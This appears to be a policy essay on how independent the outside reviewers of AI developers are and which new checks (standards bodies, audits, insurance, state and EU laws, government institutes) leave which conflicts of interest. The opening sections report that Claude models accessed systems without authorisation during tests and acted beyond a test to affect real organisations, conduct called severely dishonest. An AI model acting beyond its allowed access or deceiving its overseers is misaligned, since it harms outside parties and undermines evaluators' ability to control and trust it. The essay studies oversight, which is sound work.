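The prospect of an outside review sometimes improves a developer's own search. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found the three cases of unauthorised access by Claude, but it missed another set of records. The company noticed that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

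The fourth case dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In March, METR had been somewhat reassured that the model had been in public use without major incidents. The January case happened during a test, so METR's statement was still accurate, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about this serious incident at the time. An outside reviewer who relies on the company's list of incidents won't learn about incidents the company hasn't found.

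Government testers found a more serious problem with another Anthropic model. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so its assessment was not lenient. But the institute had made the incident public in August, so Anthropic would have had trouble playing it down in October.

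The institute had a conflict of interest too. It had deliberately left the internet connected during the test, as it usually did at the time, so when it investigated the model, it was also investigating its own safety precautions. An outside red team therefore needs someone to check its work as well. The institute published a report on the incident and no longer leaves the connection on.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of independence, because the developers and outsiders used different tests, had different skills and saw different information, much as OpenAI and the UK institute did when they tested Astra. A study like the one in Gujarat would randomly assign reviewers to models, give them all the same access and vary only who chose and paid them. Nobody appears to have run such a study with AI.

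### Friends, funders and future access

METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses. It says donations fund its work, though companies have given it access to their models and free credits for using them. In the six months before August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, so it is unlikely to soften a report to keep receiving free credits. Its need for access is a more serious weakness, because no law requires companies to grant it, and METR has acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

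Personal ties could also influence METR's judgement. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. The second argument is stronger, because METR can manage a disclosed conflict but can't stop a company from ending the arrangement.

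Evaluators and developers may also share funders. According to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving directs roughly 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He and three others wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed that year. The newsletter found no evidence that his job had influenced any grant, and METR has deliberately sought donors elsewhere.

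Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, shows the effect of depending on a few donors more clearly. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. The newsletter could not establish why revenue fell. Redwood drew on its savings to keep working, but a group in that position would find it hard to offend a major donor or turn down a company's contract.

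Reviewers can still criticize a developer when their funder has a stake in it. SaferAI, a group that rates companies' safety practices, gets most of its support from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. It has ranked Anthropic first among the companies it rates, but has also lowered Anthropic's score three times. This is some evidence of independence, although nobody can know what scores SaferAI would have given with a different funder.

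Even a reviewer with secure funding may learn less if the company's staff are afraid to talk. Some staff may be afraid since OpenAI dismissed one of METR's contacts in October 2026.

Stricter rules on personal ties would exclude many of the people who know how to evaluate advanced models, because most of them have worked at the same few companies or know people there. Changing who selects the reviewers might be easier than finding reviewers with no connections. In Gujarat, some auditors became more honest when the factories they audited could no longer hire or dismiss them. AI developers could let an outside body choose their reviewers from a list of qualified groups, and guarantee those groups access to several future models, so that reviewers would risk much less by writing a critical report.

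## Which outside checks are being added, and which conflicts do they leave?

METR can review an AI company only if the company agrees. In 2026, companies and governments proposed or adopted several checks that could make outside review more regular. Most of them give outsiders a larger role in measuring risk, but the developer still decides whether to release a model. The European Union comes closest to taking that decision away from the developer, because it can force a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market.

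| Check | Status in December 2026 | Tasks it moves outside the developer | Main conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry standards body | Planned | Setting standards for judging risk, perhaps some measuring | AI companies would pay for it |
| White House accord | Signed in September | Some measuring | Developers can choose their auditors |
| Licensed private verifiers | Early laws in California and Connecticut | Measuring and judging | Developers would usually choose and pay the verifier |
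| Compulsory insurance | Proposed | Measuring and judging | Insurers would not bear the largest losses |
| California and New York laws | California's in force, New York's from January 2027 | None completely | Developers write their own safety frameworks |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against large model developers since August | All four, if the European Commission uses its powers | The Commission also promotes AI |
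| US and UK testing institutes | Operating | Measuring and some publishing | Their departments promote AI, and their governments buy it |

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the three companies were aiming to open it around the turn of the year, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It does not appear to have opened by early December.

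The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. But Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has explained how it would enforce its standards. The companies also had not decided whether it would run tests itself. Without the power to enforce standards and run tests, it would move only part of the judging outside the developer, which would still do the measuring, stopping and publishing.

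Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. The law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Members fund it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. People from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on its board.

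The planned Authority would be funded like FINRA but, unlike FINRA, would have no government supervisor. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the White House dropped a draft order after resistance inside the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to Li Jia (李佳) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

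Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because testing needs expensive experts and a lot of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this with companies paying for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends funding the standards only with money from outside the industry, while AI companies could help pay for shared testing equipment. This seems a good division, since a company that pays for computers has less influence over the result than one that pays the people who define "safe".

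Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Large companies could write standards that smaller ones can't afford to meet. The Authority could also cover too few companies. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape its first evaluations, which would leave members competing with companies that did not have to follow the same standards.

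The companies are also looking for leaders in a small pool of people. The possible scientific advisers reportedly include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's testing institute. The companies had not approached everyone on the list. Both are clearly qualified, but Christiano would help set standards for OpenAI, which the foundation controls.

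### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

Other industries have tried to police themselves after a disaster. In 1984, a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that its members had to follow. At first, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalty for a company that did little to follow the codes.

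In a 2000 study of the programme, business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox used pollution records from 1987 to 1996 and found that members were cutting their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Members had been dirtier to begin with, and companies had chosen whether to join the association, so the study can't prove that joining slowed their progress. But it suggests that some companies used membership to improve their reputation instead of their plants.

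A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more than similar plants owned by non-members. In separate work, however, they found that members had fewer accidents. One possible explanation, based on the release model, is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Self-regulation may therefore have worked better where the companies bore more of the harm.

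The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a better record. American nuclear companies founded it in 1979, after Three Mile Island, and all of them joined. About every two years, it inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. It grades the plant and privately shares the grade with the other companies' chief executives. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and one or fewer a year by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't account for the whole drop, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period.

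Nuclear companies had strong reasons to police one another. They feared that one more accident, at any company, could close every plant in the country. Most sold electricity in separate areas, so they had little to gain from another company's trouble. The industry's insurer also used INPO's grades in setting premiums.

INPO still needed a regulator's backing. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner hadn't fixed the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner, and the owner's top executives soon left. INPO can also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

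AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's incentives, because an attack by one company's agents can bring tougher rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers, so a company that slows down may lose business to one that doesn't. Based on the published plans, the Standards Authority looks closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. It would have a better chance of resembling INPO if it inspected members itself and a regulator or insurer punished those that ignored the results.

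FINRA's handling of the financier Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud shows that even legal powers and a federal supervisor don't guarantee effective oversight. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's own board found that FINRA had received credible warnings years before the fraud collapsed but had not investigated properly. Its federal supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had also been slow to act.

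### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

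1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should also stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

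This is roughly the three lines model with an outside auditor added. It could improve on current practice at companies that lack an internal audit team or a strong board committee. But the accord is only about a page long and leaves out the terms that matter most for independence. A company could pick a friendly auditor, limit what the auditor sees and keep the report private. The auditor would do some of the measuring, but the company would still judge the risk, decide on the release and choose what to publish.

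President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump's adviser David Sacks argues that existing laws would punish negligent companies, but safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*).

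The government could partly enforce the accord without a new law. Federal agencies could make an independent audit a condition of their contracts. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, for instance by advertising an outside audit that never took place. Investors in a public company such as Anthropic could sue over a similar lie. These methods work best against false statements and would do little about a company that openly hired a weak auditor.

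Congress could also turn the accord into law, which its text mentions as a possibility. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. This would be a large improvement because the company could no longer hide a bad report, though it might still choose its auditors. The agency would also need the power to act on the reports. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants rules that force companies to fix the faults testers find.

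### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed a system called regulatory markets. A government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that did a poor job.

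Supporters think private specialists can understand AI better than government officials do and change their rules faster. The system could let people outside the developer measure and judge its models. It might also give them the power to stop a release, if the law barred developers from releasing a model without a certificate.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the usual versions of this idea are seriously flawed because developers would choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier could then attract customers by being easy to satisfy. Random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove this temptation, but also the competition for customers that Hadfield relies on, though verifiers could still compete for licences.

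Government supervision is supposed to keep lenient verifiers out of the market. That could work for self-driving cars, because officials could compare the number of crashes among different verifiers' customers. AI catastrophes are too rare for that comparison, and a careless verifier and a careful one might both have perfect records for years. The government would therefore have to judge the verifiers' methods, which requires the same technical knowledge it was hoping they would supply.

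Some American states have begun to test outside verification of AI. Connecticut's pilot lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a developer defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for approving verification organisations. The other requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

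An earlier version of the first law would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. This protection might have encouraged companies to seek certification, but it would also have lowered *s*, the share of the harm they bear. If a lenient verifier had certified a dangerous model, its developer would have become less cautious and victims would have found it harder to get compensation.

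The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. OpenAI supports it. Developers would still typically choose the verifier, but would have less control over who learned the results.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect the model carefully and charge more for a dangerous one. Like a licensed verifier, the insurer would measure and judge the risk. It could also stop a release by refusing cover, if the law made insurance a condition of release.

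The developer in the earlier example gains 100 from releasing a model that could cause 10,000 of harm. If the law requires it to fully insure against 5,000 of that harm, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium at a 5% risk is 250, so the release loses money. Leaving aside any other losses, the developer must cut the risk below 2% to make a profit. Without insurance, it accepted a risk of up to 10%.

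The limit on cover is a weakness. If the possible harm rises to 100,000 but the developer still insures only 5,000 of it, the highest risk it will accept stays at 2%, when it would be 0.1% if the developer had to pay for all the harm. Raising the required cover would help only as long as insurers were willing to sell it. In the 1950s they would not sell enough cover for nuclear reactors, so the government provided more.

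Insurers also have no history of claims for AI catastrophes from which to set a fair premium, whereas car insurers can study millions of accidents. They might charge far too little, or so much that useful models stay off the market. Premiums can also reflect only the harm that a court would make the developer pay for, so damage that victims can't trace to a particular model would barely affect them.

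An insurer can have its own reasons to be lenient. It collects premiums every year, while the disaster may never happen, and its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. The large American insurer AIG earned fees for years by guaranteeing top-rated slices of the CDOs that rating agencies had judged too generously, and the US government had to rescue it in 2008. Regulators could reduce this danger by making AI insurers hold more capital, though that would raise premiums.

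Insurance would probably work better for frequent, moderate harms, such as leaks of personal data, than for catastrophes. It would also do little to get findings published, because an insurer has no reason to share them with competitors or the public. A law could require insurers to give their inspection reports to a regulator.

### The laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report certain incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for these companies.

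*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards but requires evidence that officials can use to check them and write better rules later. This is reasonable when nobody knows what good rules would look like, but it depends heavily on what companies have to report. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that kill or injure people, so the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified.

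Of the people who wrote or advised on the Ziosi report, one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives incident reports. These moves suggest that few people work on these questions. They spread expertise, and there is no sign that they affected the report, but they leave the state with fewer reviewers who have no ties to the companies.

New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also creates an AI oversight office within the state's financial regulator, which has experience inspecting powerful companies. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement for yearly outside audits. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

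In September 2026, Newsom went beyond SB 53 by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The vetoed bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year.

### The EU AI Act

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, and to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

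The developer still does most of the checking in ordinary cases. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it does not require every developer to hire an outside reviewer. The code of practice goes further and calls for independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluators and initially decides whether an exception applies.

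The Act, which many companies consider strict, also covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It lets the makers of most of these systems certify their own compliance without an outside body.

The Commission has a conflict of interest too, because the office that enforces the rules on general-purpose models belongs to a department that also promotes European AI. Since most of the leading models come from the United States, strict enforcement would hurt European developers relatively little, but it could deprive European businesses of the best models and bring trade threats from Washington. The Commission may therefore be less concerned than an American regulator about protecting developers' profits, but no less worried about losing access to their products.

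### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can tell a regulator about problems that their company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Their employer may not punish them for warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously and must tell them what happens next.

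SB 53 might not have helped the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to Koch. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those employees may safely report to. If companies are to rely more on outside reviewers, legislators could add accredited reviewers to the list and define what staff may tell them. Companies would still need some protection for secrets unrelated to safety.

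The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers who report to the authorities and, in some circumstances, to the public. The RAISE Act has no such protection, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labour law. None of these laws helps an employee who never learns about a danger because the company restricts the information to a few people.

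### The US and UK testing institutes

Government institutes could measure risk without depending on developers for money. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain has the AI Security Institute, which tested Astra and Claude Mythos 5. But neither can block a release, and both still depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to which developers could voluntarily submit models (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and also tasked it with guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation, so it is now supposed to find faults in American models while defending their makers abroad.

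In autumn 2025, for example, the centre reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results proved that American AI "dominates". The findings may well have been correct, but the centre's staff would have had more trouble publishing the opposite result.

The White House also faces a conflict between safety and growth. In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. In June he signed a later version that set up a voluntary collaboration with the companies, according to Fortune (2026). The Atomic Energy Commission faced similar pressure to put a national race ahead of unanswered safety questions. The Commerce Department has stronger powers, such as export controls, but political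 leaders decide when to use them.

Britain's institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wants more people and companies to use AI. In 2025 the department argued that the country's market for AI assurance could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the government removed barriers to wider adoption. That gives the department a reason to support checking as an industry, but not to support checks that slow adoption.

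The department also signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025 covering investment in Britain, the use of AI in public services and cooperation with the institute on security research. In the same agreement, the government was seeking investment from OpenAI, considering it as a supplier and arranging to study the risks of its models.

Being a customer can also make a government more careful. If tax offices and armed forces rely on a model, officials want to know whether it can leak secrets or exceed its instructions. This incentive is strongest before the government commits to a model, because once thousands of officials depend on it, a finding that it is unsafe would disrupt public services and embarrass the ministers who bought it.

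The British institute has so far published unwelcome results, including those of its tests on Astra and Claude Mythos 5. But these results embarrassed American companies and the institute itself more than the British government, so they don't show what would happen if the institute found a serious fault in a system that ministers had just introduced across the health service.

Lawmakers could protect the institutes without moving them out of their departments. The law could give the institutes a right to test models before release and let their directors send findings to Parliament or Congress without a minister's approval. Congress gave the Pentagon's weapons-testing office similar independence in 1983. The 2025 cuts to that office suggest that the institutes would also need protected budgets.
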